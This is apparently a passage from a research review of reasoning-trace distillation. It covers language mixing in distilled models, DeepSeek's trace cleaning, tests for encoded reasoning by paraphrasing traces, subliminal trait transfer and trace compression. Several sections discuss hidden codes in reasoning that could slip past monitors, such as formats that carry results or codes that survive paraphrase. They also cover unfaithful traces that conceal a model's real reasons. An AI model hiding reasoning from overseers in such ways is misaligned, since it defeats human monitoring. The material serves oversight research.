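Liu and colleagues tested three distilled models, with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, on AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. On average, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the sentences at each position in the trace, so the students had not reverted to their pre-distillation reasoning on new questions.

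The boosted share is probably too high, because the distilled model wrote all the sentences and tends to give its own sentences high probabilities. But the method passed a useful check. When Liu and colleagues replaced the true teacher with a model that had not taught the student, the share of teacher sentences fell sharply and the share of student sentences rose.

Teacher sentences were more common in correct responses, and they were most common near the start, where the model analyses the question and plans its work. Boosted sentences appeared more often in wrong responses from the two smaller models, but more often in the later parts of correct responses from the largest. Many boosted sentences checked earlier work or changed approach, so distillation had strengthened behaviours that the students already had.

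A student's odd habit after training may be one it already had. A phrase that the student and the teacher both used occasionally can become frequent after training, and confirming that the student already used it requires a sample from the original student.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, teacher sentences quickly came to dominate after about 4,000 tokens, roughly the longest text the original student could handle. The student had few habits of its own beyond that length, so a teacher's quirks may well be strongest there.

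The study did not measure readability. A garbled line that the teacher often writes and the original student never wrote would count as a teacher sentence, as would a key step in a proof. Liu and colleagues also used the classes to choose training data. For each question they kept the response with the most teacher sentences, and average accuracy rose by 1.7 to 2.5 points compared with a random choice. This rule could favour responses full of the teacher's quirks, so a developer who adopts it should check that the selected responses are legible.

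### When the student cannot follow the teacher

In February 2025, Li and colleagues reported that small students often learn less from long, sophisticated traces than from short, plain ones. They called this the small-model learnability gap. They trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 competition problems, once with long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and once with short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. With the long traces, a Qwen2.5 student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 7.1 points lower on average, and one with 32 billion scored 13.7 points higher. The advantage shifted from short traces to long ones between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

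The changes in "wait" and "But" are consistent with the concern that a small student learns to write words that signal a check without learning to carry one out. But Li and colleagues measured accuracy and word ranks, and did not test whether the students' checks had any effect.

To fix this, they mixed one long trace with every four short ones. A Qwen2.5 student with 3 billion parameters averaged 45.9% when trained on this mixture, against 40.3% with only long traces and 43.4% with only short ones. Such a mixture should also dilute any quirk found only in the long traces, although nobody has measured that.

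Kajitsuka and colleagues re-examined these results in April 2026, using the same training data but adding each student's score before distillation. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse, so the earlier experiments had mostly compared how much it harmed each student. Kajitsuka and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning overwrote abilities the students already had.

They also objected that the earlier study trained only on problems that both teachers solved. This restriction isolates the effect of the traces but removes a strong teacher's advantage on harder problems. Their new test used 15 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, kept every correct trace from each teacher, and included only students smaller than their teachers.

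A weaker teacher sometimes did better with the smallest students but lost its advantage as the students grew. Among the tasks where distillation helped, this happened in 8 of 11 for the comparison between a small and a large teacher, but in only 2 of 10 for the comparison between short and long traces. When one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did at least as well as the other teacher's students.

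This weakens the case for avoiding long traces just because a student is small. The drop in mathematics accuracy is more useful for thinking about readability. A student that loses accuracy has taken on its teacher's style without any benefit, so a developer should discard that run before worrying about its wording. Kajitsuka and colleagues did not grade the students' traces, so their results can't show whether the less accurate students were also harder to read.

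Averages over whole benchmarks cannot tell a developer which traces a particular student will struggle with. In September 2026, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) proposed a test for individual traces in *Beyond Imitation*. They give the untrained student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct trace and let it finish four times from each point. Prefix recovery is the share of these attempts that reach the right answer:

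R_s(y) = (1/(3K)) · Σ_f Σ_k V(y_f + c_{f,k})

Here s is the student, y is the trace, y_f is the first part of the trace, c_{f,k} is the student's k-th continuation from there, and K is 4. V is 1 if the completed solution is correct and 0 if it isn't. If a student succeeds in one of its four continuations from the 25% point, two from the 50% point and all four from the 75% point, its prefix recovery is 7/12, or 58%.

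Average recovery on the same 1,000 traces was 71.0% for a Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion parameters, 85.5% for one with 1.7 billion and 91.9% for one with 4 billion. Most of the improvement came from 500 traces that Li and colleagues labelled fragile, where recovery rose from 48.0% to 84.8%. They chose these traces because the smallest student had a low success rate with them, so some of the improvement may be due to how the traces were selected.

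Prefix recovery resembles the transfer utility test, except that the reader is the student itself and the test takes place before training. A developer can use it to find traces that the student cannot follow. The student seems most likely to copy the surface form of these traces, and Li and colleagues suggest rewriting them or breaking them into smaller steps.

A high score is weak evidence that the wording is clear, however, because a student may skip over a stray Chinese phrase and still finish the problem. The formula also does not subtract how well the student does without a trace, so an easy question scores well no matter how little the trace helps.

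### Adapting to an unfamiliar style

A student may have trouble with a trace because of its style rather than its difficulty. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained copies of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 coding examples from Anthropic's Fable 5. One copy learned from Fable 5's reasoning and answers. Another learned from the same answers with new reasoning that a generator wrote in the style of the student's own model family. The table gives the share of problems solved on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks.

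| Training step | Fable 5's reasoning | Qwen-style reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 52.44% | 58.54% |
| 600 | 66.46% | 56.10% |
| 900 | 61.59% | 66.46% |
| 1,200 | 33.54% | 67.07% |
| 1,600 | 64.63% | 68.29% |

The student trained on Fable 5's reasoning lost half its score between steps 600 and 1,200 and then recovered almost all of it. Wang repeated the evaluation at step 1,200 twice and found the same drop. The score on a second set of programming tasks, MBPP+, also fell at that step, from 57.41% to 43.65%. Wang suggests that adapting to the teacher's style may have temporarily disrupted the student's coding.

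The explanation is plausible but poorly supported. Wang trained each student only once and did not shuffle the data, so an unusual batch of examples could have caused the drop. If a familiar style were enough, a third student should have done well, because it learned from the reasoning and answers of Qwen3.8-Max, a large model from its own family. It finished at only 46.95%, and its output became increasingly repetitive.

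Wang also writes that the strongest models now return only an answer or a short summary, so it is unclear how complete the Fable 5 reasoning was. Wang is promoting a service that sells the generated traces, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

The Fable 5 student performed very badly at step 1,200 but well 400 steps later, so developers have reason to evaluate several checkpoints. Wang did not grade legibility, so nobody knows whether the traces became harder to read during the drop.

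The generator of the Qwen-style traces sees the answer first and then writes reasoning that leads to it. The traces may be easy to read and learn from, but they do not record how Fable 5 reached the answer. A judge model rated them slightly more likely to be genuine than real Qwen traces (0.68 against 0.66), but this rating measures how closely they resemble Qwen's traces, not how faithful they are to Fable 5's reasoning. A student trained on them might learn to write convincing justifications for answers it reached in another way.

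### Switching languages

Language mixing is the best-documented visible quirk in distilled models. In their 2025 study, Wang and colleagues gave R1, its students and the models those students started from a set of logic puzzles in six languages. A program identified the language of each line of a trace. They then measured mixing by its entropy,

H = −Σ_l q_l log q_l

where q_l is the share of text in language l. H is 0 when all the text is in one language, and it grows as more languages appear in more equal shares. R1 itself averaged 0.15.

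| Student | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.07 | 0.23 |

All three students mixed languages more after distillation, and more than their teacher, even though DeepSeek had screened its traces for mixed languages before training. The largest increase was in Arabic, where the 70-billion-parameter student's language-mixing score rose from 0.08 to 0.51. No model scored above 0.02 on English puzzles, so a developer who tests only in English would see little of this mixing.

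A trace written entirely in English would score 0, so R1's score of 0.06 in Arabic doesn't prove that it reasoned in Arabic. Wang and colleagues suggest that the students favoured English and Chinese because the training data was mostly in those languages. DeepSeek has not published the data's language mix, so this explanation remains a guess.

To test whether mixing helps, Wang and colleagues blocked every token outside a chosen script while the three students wrote their traces. On Hindi puzzles, forcing the trace into the Latin alphabet raised accuracy by a relative 44% to 115%. Accuracy on Arabic and Japanese puzzles also rose with Latin or Chinese script, and was lowest with the native script. On English, French and Chinese puzzles, accuracy with the native script was about the same as with no restriction. Forcing Chinese script on the English and French puzzles, or Latin script on the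 Chinese ones, lowered it. The test cannot detect drift from French into English, because both use the Latin alphabet.

For an English-language product, blocking Chinese characters in the trace should lower accuracy only a little, at least on puzzles like these. A developer serving Hindi speakers has a harder choice, because the students made the most mistakes in the traces those users could read most easily.

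## Screening and rewriting traces before training

Before training a student on a teacher's traces, a developer can screen some out, or have a person or another model rewrite the traces. Either step can give the student cleaner text to copy than the teacher's raw traces.

Screening makes a quirk less common but seldom eliminates it. If 5% of a teacher's correct traces switch language and a screen removes 90% of those, about 0.5% of the remaining traces still switch, or roughly 3,100 in a training set of 600,000. Rewriting can be applied to every trace, but the student may learn the rewriter's own quirks instead.

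### How DeepSeek cleaned its traces

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes a pipeline that uses both methods. DeepSeek developed it after training an earlier model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether tags separated the trace from the answer. R1-Zero solved hard problems well, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The paper attributes the mixing to the starting model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned mostly from text in those two languages.

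For R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and trained it first on several thousand readable examples. The researchers sampled multiple traces per question from R1-Zero and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format, using rules that detected repetition and mixed languages. Annotators rewrote some traces in natural, conversational prose. A language model was then told to rewrite more traces in the same style and translate the reasoning into the language of the question, and people checked the results.

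The rewriting also changed the voice of the traces. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 writes "I" more often. DeepSeek chose this style because users find it more intuitive, but concedes that it may lead to unwarranted trust in the model. If an R1 trace reads like a person thinking aloud, that is partly because of this choice.

Next came reinforcement learning with an added reward for staying in one language:

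R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the trace)

DeepSeek added this score directly to the other rewards, in which a correct answer is worth 1. A 200-word trace with 10 Chinese words in an English context would score 0.95, so switching languages would lower the reward by 0.05. If switching raised the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points, it would still increase the average total reward.

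The pressure also depends on how hard the question is. DeepSeek's algorithm compares 16 attempts at the same question, subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. When all 16 attempts are correct and properly formatted, their rewards differ only because of language, and the division magnifies small differences. When some attempts fail, the difference between right and wrong answers outweighs the difference in language. The reward therefore probably reduces language mixing more on easy questions than on hard ones, so a developer who uses it should check for mixed languages on hard questions too.

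The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter distilled model with and without the reward. The reward kept the model's traces consistent in language, whereas without it they gradually mixed languages more as training went on. Accuracy with the reward was about the same on mathematics and slightly lower on coding. The model had already learned from cleaned examples, but without the reward this did not keep its traces clean once reinforcement learning resumed.

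The cost of the readable starting examples is harder to isolate. The table gives percentage scores at four stages of the work.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After first reinforcement learning stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
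| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

The drop in the second column mostly reflects different amounts of training rather than the effect of readability. R1-Zero had been through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, whereas the second model was V3-Base after fine-tuning on a small dataset, and the researchers attribute the loss to the dataset's size. In the final column, R1 overtook R1-Zero on AIME and coding but still scored lower on CNMO and GPQA, so readable traces may have hurt performance on those two tests. But R1 also trained on a lot of general material that R1-Zero never saw, so these scores can't show whether readability caused the difference.

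DeepSeek then sampled fresh traces from the model in the third column, kept the correct ones and screened them again. The researchers write that the output was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", and they removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. They added about 200,000 others on subjects such as writing and factual questions, for a total of 804,745. The full set contained 395,285 examples of mathematics, 211,129 of code, 10,395 of logic, 10,124 of science and 177,812 of general material. The paper gives no count of the traces removed by the screen, so outsiders can't judge how strict the screen was.

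DeepSeek produced the traces in some of the general examples by prompting an ordinary chat model, rather than through reinforcement learning. It instructed the model to write out its thinking before answering, in short paragraphs, with a conversational tone and no technical formatting. A student trained on the full set therefore learned partly from tidy reasoning written to follow style instructions.

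DeepSeek fine-tuned six distilled models on the 804,745 examples, going through the set two or three times. Wang and colleagues tested three of these students and found that they still mixed languages, and did so more than R1. Part of the reason may be that R1, after training on the same examples, had another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning that included the language reward, while the students had no reinforcement learning. The students' traces came from a checkpoint older than R1, for which nobody has published a language-mixing score.

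The choice of questions probably mattered as well. Guo and colleagues describe the mathematics and general questions as mainly Chinese and English, which supports Wang and colleagues' guess about why students drifted into those languages on Arabic and Hindi puzzles. Screening can remove a trace that switches from Arabic to English, but it can't supply examples of reasoning that stays in Arabic, so a developer who wants readable traces in a language has to include good traces in that language in the training set.

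### Rewording every trace

DeepSeek's rules work for quirks that someone can describe in advance. Encoded reasoning is harder to screen for because the text may look normal.

Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* tests for a hidden code in reasoning traces by rewording them. If a model needs such a code to solve problems, a student trained on the reworded traces should do worse than one trained on the originals.

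Fabien Roger, who ran the experiment in 2025, took 10,000 correct mathematics traces from an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them under rules that standardised the wording. It sampled at a temperature of 1, so its phrasing was partly random. He dropped both versions of a trace when the paraphrase was more than 25% longer or shorter than the original, which happened about 10% of the time. He then fine-tuned one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, from before reinforcement learning, on the originals and another on the paraphrases, and tested both students on the MATH benchmark.

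The two students scored almost the same, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point on each score. Roger later multiplied the gap between them by five to estimate that encoded reasoning could account for at most about 7 points of accuracy, which implies a gap of about 1.4 points.

He also trained students on traces that he had changed in other ways:

| Change to the traces | Effect on MATH accuracy |
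|---|---|
| Paraphrase in separate chunks | Lower than with the originals |
| Paraphrase, with four weaker base models | Much lower overall, but little difference between paraphrases and originals |
| Delete 5% of words at random | Slightly lower |
| Delete 20% of words at random | Much lower |
| Replace the trace with nothing | Poor |
| Replace the trace with counting from 1 to 3,000 | Poor |

The last two rows show that the benefit of a long trace doesn't come merely from the extra computation a model does when it writes more tokens. If it did, counting to 3,000 should also have helped, but it didn't.

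The results for chunked paraphrases are less reassuring, because student accuracy fell. Chunking may have broken up a code that the whole-trace paraphrases had preserved, or the style may just have been harder for students to imitate because it was less consistent from one chunk to the next. Roger also hadn't filtered the chunked paraphrases by length, so the comparison isn't exact. Anthropic reports that the loss was larger in small models, although Roger has said that this detail came from earlier results.

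The effect of deleting words is ambiguous in the same way. Deletion would damage a fragile code, but it also produces text unlike anything a base model has learned to write. But the loss was no larger for original traces than for paraphrased ones. If the originals had contained a fragile code that paraphrasing removed, deleting words should have caused a larger loss for them.

### How much code could survive a paraphrase

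Roger's multiplication by five rests on a simple argument. Let G be the accuracy lost after paraphrasing and s the share of the code that the paraphrase destroys. If accuracy falls in proportion to the damage, the total contribution of the code is

E = G / s

Roger judged from the paraphrases that they must have broken at least 20% of the links between wording and later reasoning. With s = 0.2, the benefit from encoded reasoning (E) is at most five times the gap (G), or about 7 points. Removing the trace lowered the score by more than 50 points, so most of the benefit had to come from ordinary, readable steps. Developers can use the same calculation to set an alarm level. Roger wrote that a gap of about 5 points on a new model would worry him a lot, because up to 25 points (5 × 5) could then come from encoded reasoning.

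The assumption that accuracy falls in proportion is weak. If a code stored each result in several places, losing 20% of the copies would not reduce accuracy, and G would be zero however much the model relied on the code. Roger noted that a small amount of visible reasoning may produce most of the 50-point benefit, which would make a comparison with that figure less reassuring.

Critics of the experiment also pointed out that a paraphrase can translate a code without destroying it. Suppose a model wrote numbered lists for even results and bulleted lists for odd ones. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet always swapped the two formats, the student could learn the reversed code just as easily. The standardising rules and random sampling were meant to prevent this, and the published examples show a good deal of standardisation. But Roger accepted that nobody knows how thoroughly the paraphrases scrambled the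 wording. Two Claude models might also share a code, so that one preserves what the other wrote. Roger thought this unlikely but agreed that other paraphrasers would make a better test.

Paraphrasing also doesn't remove unfaithful arguments. If a trace contains plausible arguments for an answer the model chose for other, unstated reasons, a good paraphrase keeps those arguments, and a student trained on it can learn to leave out its real reasons too.

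The result also covers only mathematics and traces with a generous length allowance. A model under strong pressure to write briefly may be more likely to pack information into odd places. Still, to improve readability, a developer with a strong rewriting model can reword every trace in a mathematics set and probably lose very little accuracy.

### Quirks that the rewriter adds

Two sets of example traces that Anthropic published with the experiment show that paraphrasing can change the meaning of a trace, a problem that accuracy does not measure. In one, Claude calculated the cosecant of 330° as −2, then wrote "Actually, hang on" and went back to check. The paraphrase replaced those words with "This is wrong", although the answer was right and Claude had only expressed doubt.

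The student picked up the habit. On the same problem, it worked out the correct sine and cosine, then wrote "This is wrong" and started on something else. It also put labels such as "Doing conversion:" before its calculations, a pattern that came from the paraphraser. One paraphrase of another problem contained "This doesn't help with X", which looks like a template that the paraphraser did not fill in.

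These sentences are all easy to read, so a legibility grader would find little wrong with them. But a monitor that looks for places where the model catches a mistake would now count many that never happened. The examples come from only two mathematics problems, and Anthropic gives no rate for such errors. A developer who rewrites traces should still compare a random sample with the originals, checking expressions of doubt especially carefully, because a rewriter can turn "maybe" into "no" without affecting the final answer.

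Paraphrasing a trace while the model is still writing it would be a more direct test for codes, because the model would have to continue from the reworded text. In Roger's preliminary version, asking the model to divide its thoughts into blocks lowered accuracy on MATH by 7%, even without paraphrasing. Anyone who repeats the test also needs to measure accuracy with blocks but no paraphrasing, or a drop caused by the distracting instruction will look like evidence of a code.

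### Whether students need traces that make sense

Students may learn from traces for reasons unrelated to what the traces mean. If so, optimizing traces for student accuracy won't necessarily preserve their meaning. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) raised this possibility in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, which studied an older form of distillation. They trained small students on answers together with a larger model's reasoning, and varied the reasoning's position and content.

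Students did consistently better when the reasoning came after the answer. Such a student writes its answer before any reasoning, so the reasoning can't guide the answer at test time and the benefit must come from training. Students gained just as reliably from reasoning with its words in random order, and a few key tokens were enough to match the gain from the full text. On tasks like these, the trace may serve mainly as a list of hints about what matters in the question.

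This doesn't hold for reasoning models on hard problems. Roger's student did badly on MATH with an empty trace, so it needed the text at test time. How much a student depends on meaningful steps seems to vary with the task, and a developer can measure this with little extra effort by also training a student on answers alone.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, included that comparison. They used questions for which a program could write a trace and check every step. One question was who else employed a man while he worked at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The trace first gives the time relation ("during") and then the fact that answers the question, that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975.

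For a second training set, the program put a wrong relation and an irrelevant fact into each trace but kept the correct answer. A third set had answers but no traces. The table shows the percentage of new questions that students trained on each set answered correctly. CoTemp QA contains questions about overlapping periods, MARCO contains real search queries with supporting passages, and bAbI contains short reading exercises.

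| Test and student | No traces | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

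Training on wrong traces gave better results than training on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons. After training on wrong traces, the small Llama model answered the question about Haigazian University correctly, but its trace cited a job at an air force college in 1959. The trace is easy to read but would mislead anyone who used it to check the answer.

A filter that checks only final answers would keep every example in the wrong-trace set, and the students trained on that set learned its errors. On CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B named the right relation in 47% of its traces after training on correct traces and in 20% after training on wrong ones, although its answers were better after training on the wrong ones.

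These tasks are poor evidence about reasoning in general, however, because students trained without traces beat students trained with correct traces in five of the seven comparisons. If a task hardly needs a trace, the trace's content is unlikely to matter much. Bhambri and colleagues also read too much into a statistical test on the two smaller models trained with wrong traces. The test found no relation between correct traces and correct answers, and they conclude that the two are independent, but the test could have missed a relation.

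### The traces that people found hardest to read

A second experiment in the same study compared four kinds of trace for CoTemp QA. The first set contained R1 traces with correct answers. GPT-4o mini turned these into summaries for the second set and explanations for the third. The fourth set contained the program's own correct traces.

R1's traces produced the most accurate student for every model except Qwen3-8B, with the largest improvement in the small Llama model. The program's short, correct traces produced the least accurate students. Bhambri and colleagues then paid 100 people to rate the traces, 25 for each kind. Each person saw five questions with their answers and traces, and rated the traces from 1 to 5.

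| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Understood why the model concluded what it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Saw no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

People rated R1's traces worst on every measure, and the difference from the program's traces was statistically significant. A 2025 workshop paper, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, reports the same four kinds of trace, number of participants and pattern of results. It appears to describe the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication.

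The ratings seem to conflict with the near-perfect legibility scores that Emmons and colleagues' autorater gave to R1. The autorater judged whether a person could understand the text, while these participants also reported how tiring it was to read. A long, repetitive trace about a simple question can be in clear English and still be tiring. Both measures matter to someone who has to review hundreds of traces a day.

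A developer who compares the four sets only by student accuracy will usually choose the R1 traces, the ones people liked least. The effect may be smaller than the study suggests, because the four sets differ in content as well as style. Summaries drop intermediate steps, and a student might do worse without those steps even if clear prose does it no harm. Roger's paraphrases kept nearly the full length of the originals and lost about a point. Together, the two experiments suggest that rewording does little harm and that the losses come from cutting.

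The experiment has two further limitations. The researchers capped training examples at 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off longer R1 traces, and the 25 participants read only five questions, which is a small sample of texts.

Bhambri and colleagues recommend training a model on whatever works best and using a second process to write explanations for users. This is reasonable for a product that needs a pleasant explanation, but it does little for oversight, because the explanation is a new text written after the fact. Catching a model that uses a leaked answer key requires monitoring the text in which the model did its work, and people still find that text exhausting to read.

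### Traits that pass through a text filter

Even a perfect screen for visible quirks can let other traits through. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a student can pick up a teacher's preference from data that never mentions it, an effect called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on open models and tried to find out when the effect occurs.

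The teacher gets an instruction that it loves cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter deletes every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student, which starts as the same model without the instruction, learns from 10,000 of the remaining lists, in which no reader could have found the preference for cats. In some cases, the student then says "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

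A short calculation shows why a shared starting model might matter. It applies to a teacher that someone has made by slightly changing the student's starting weights. Let d be that change, and let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. A small training step with step size η, which reduces the squared difference between these outputs, changes the student's weights by

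Δ = η Jᵀ J d

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

d · Δ = η |Jd|² ≥ 0

So the first training step never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are about. Training on number lists can therefore also move the student towards other behaviours that the teacher's changed weights produce. If the student starts from a different model, its weights don't correspond to the teacher's, and the calculation gives no reason to expect those behaviours to transfer.

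The calculation gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and it covers only the first small step. It also doesn't apply directly to the cat experiment, where the teacher differs from the student by an instruction rather than by its weights. Experiments are needed to measure how strong the effect is, and Nief and colleagues found it fragile.

They mostly trained students with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction:

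W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

B and A are narrow matrices of rank r, which limits how complex the correction can be, and α controls the correction's strength. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves transferred best at rank 64. The effect was weak or absent at much lower or higher ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 but not in Meta's Llama 3.1.

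The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation, also made a large difference. Before training, Qwen's answers mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time. After training at rank 32 with Qwen's default system prompt, this rose to 50.4% when tested with the same prompt, but only to 12.9% when tested without one. By switching the learned correction on and off at individual tokens, the researchers traced most of the effect for cats and eagles to the word "Qwen" in that prompt.

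This evidence doesn't quite show that the whole phenomenon is an artefact of LoRA. Nief and colleagues report that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains a model. Even if the effect is limited to LoRA, it could still turn up in ordinary distillation, because many developers use LoRA to save computing resources.

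Nief and colleagues measured preferences for animals, trees and bands and did not grade the legibility of reasoning traces, so their results can't show whether a habit such as switching languages would pass to a student through clean traces. If it did, a developer would see nothing wrong in the data and would have to find the habit in the student's own output. The wolf result suggests testing the student with both the system prompt it had during training and the one it will have in deployment, because a trait can be obvious under one and nearly absent under the other.

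Rewriting traces might remove more of a hidden signal than screening them, because it replaces words the teacher chose. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues in which the signal no longer passed to the student when training ignored the tokens that teacher and student would have predicted differently. Paraphrasing with a model from another family would change many of these tokens in prose but leave most numbers and equations unchanged, and numbers were enough to transmit the signal in the original experiment.

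## Pruning, token skipping and shorter rewrites

Long traces cost money, both when a developer trains a student on them and each time the student writes one. Developers therefore often shorten the teacher's stored traces before training, which they can do in three ways. Token skipping deletes individual words and symbols, step pruning deletes whole steps, and rewriting uses a second model to write a shorter version of the trace. Developers can also get shorter traces by rewarding brevity during reinforcement learning or by training a model on its own shortest correct answers.

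Roger's paraphrases changed the wording of traces but barely shortened them. Cutting a trace to half or a tenth of its length also changes which parts of the reasoning the student trains on.

### One trace at half length

Suppose a baker packs 50 rolls into bags of 6, sells only full bags and charges $4 a bag. A teacher that has to work out her earnings might write:

> 50 ÷ 6 is 8 with 2 left over. She sells only full bags, so the 2 spare rolls earn nothing. Wait, is it 8? 6 × 8 = 48, so yes. Therefore she earns 8 × 4 = 32 dollars.

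The table illustrates what each method might leave. The examples are invented, and the length counts every word, number and symbol.

| Version | Text | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | As above | 41 |
| Token skipping | 50 ÷ 6 8 2 left only full bags 6 × 8 = 48 8 × 4 = 32 dollars | 20 |
| Step pruning | 50 ÷ 6 is 8 with 2 left over. Therefore she earns 8 × 4 = 32 dollars. | 18 |
| Rewriting | Eight full bags use 48 of the 50 rolls, and only full bags sell, so 8 × 4 = 32 dollars. | 21 |

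Token skipping kept all the calculations but dropped "so", "therefore" and "wait". The string "48 8 × 4" runs two calculations together. Without "Wait, is it 8?", the multiplication 6 × 8 = 48 looks like a step towards the answer, although the teacher used it to check its division.

The pruned version is grammatical, but it omits the check and the reason the two spare rolls don't count. The rewrite is the easiest to follow and keeps that reason, but it gives the number of bags with no sign that the teacher had doubted it.

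Emmons and colleagues' autorater would probably score the token-skipped version low on legibility and the pruned version lower on coverage. The rewrite would score well on both. But a monitor would find no sign in any of the three that the teacher was unsure.

### Skipping tokens

Xia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TokenSkip*, trained models to write clipped traces at a length the user chooses. Their method has four steps:

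1. The model writes traces for a set of questions, and an answer filter removes those with wrong answers.
2. A small separate model, LLMLingua-2, scores each token by the probability that it is important. Its developers had GPT-4 label tokens as important or unimportant, then trained the small model to predict the labels from the whole text.
3. For each trace, a program picks a ratio γ at random from 0.5, 0.6 and so on up to 1. It keeps that share of the tokens, choosing those with the highest scores, and leaves them in their original order. It does not shorten the answer.
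4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the question, the value of γ, the shortened trace and the answer.

The paper's formula keeps tokens that score above the γ-th percentile. Taken literally, that would keep a share of 1 − γ, but the experiments treat γ as the share kept, so anyone who reimplements the method should check the cutoff.

To use the trained model, the user puts γ after the question. The paper's example of a shortened trace, about three people's ages, includes the passage "Deanna 26 Marcus five younger 26 - 5 21". The table gives results for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (500 competition problems).

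| Requested γ | Actual ratio, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K | Actual ratio, MATH-500 | Accuracy, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 86.7% | 1.00 | 48.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 86.1% | 0.89 | 47.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 82.5% | 0.69 | 46.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 78.2% | 0.58 | 40.2% |

Larger models lost less accuracy. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct went from 313 tokens to 181 on GSM8K, and its accuracy fell by less than 0.4 points. Simpler methods worked badly on the same problems. Asking the original Llama model to use half as many words shortened its traces by only 11%, and stopping it at about half its usual length reduced its accuracy to 7%. But these models write only a few hundred tokens of reasoning, so the results may not carry over to models that write thousands.

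Whether token skipping removes a teacher's quirks depends on how tokens are scored. An older method, Selective Context, scores a token by how surprising it is, −log p, where p is the probability a language model gives it. The stray "teapot" from the earlier example would score far higher than the correct "25". The program would keep "teapot" and delete the predictable words around it, so stray words would make up a larger share of the training text than of the teacher's original text. LLMLingua-2 might well delete "teapot", since it estimates importance rather than surprise.

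With either score, deletion teaches the student a clipped grammar that the teacher, which wrote full sentences, never used. The ratio in the prompt limits the damage. With γ set to 1, the trained Llama model averaged 213.6 tokens on GSM8K, against 213.2 before training, so it had not started shortening its traces by default. A developer could ask for full traces on tasks that people will review. But if the model has already answered with a clipped trace, running it again for a full trace does not show how it reached the first answer.

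Xia and colleagues argue that compression preserves interpretability because a language model can turn a compressed trace back into full sentences. In their example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does this correctly. This is reasonable evidence that a model can follow compressed arithmetic, and a monitor might be able to as well. But the restored trace also contains equations, such as M = L / 2, that were not in the original. If the program had deleted "Wait, is it 8?", the remaining text would contain no sign of it, and the restoring model would probably write a fluent solution that expresses no doubt. A reader could mistake that solution for what the first model wrote.

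### Pruning whole steps

Step pruning avoids clipped grammar because it deletes complete sentences or lines. A program splits the trace into steps, scores each one and removes those with the lowest scores. One possible score is the average entropy of a step,

H(s) = −(1/|s|) · Σ_{t ∈ s} Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

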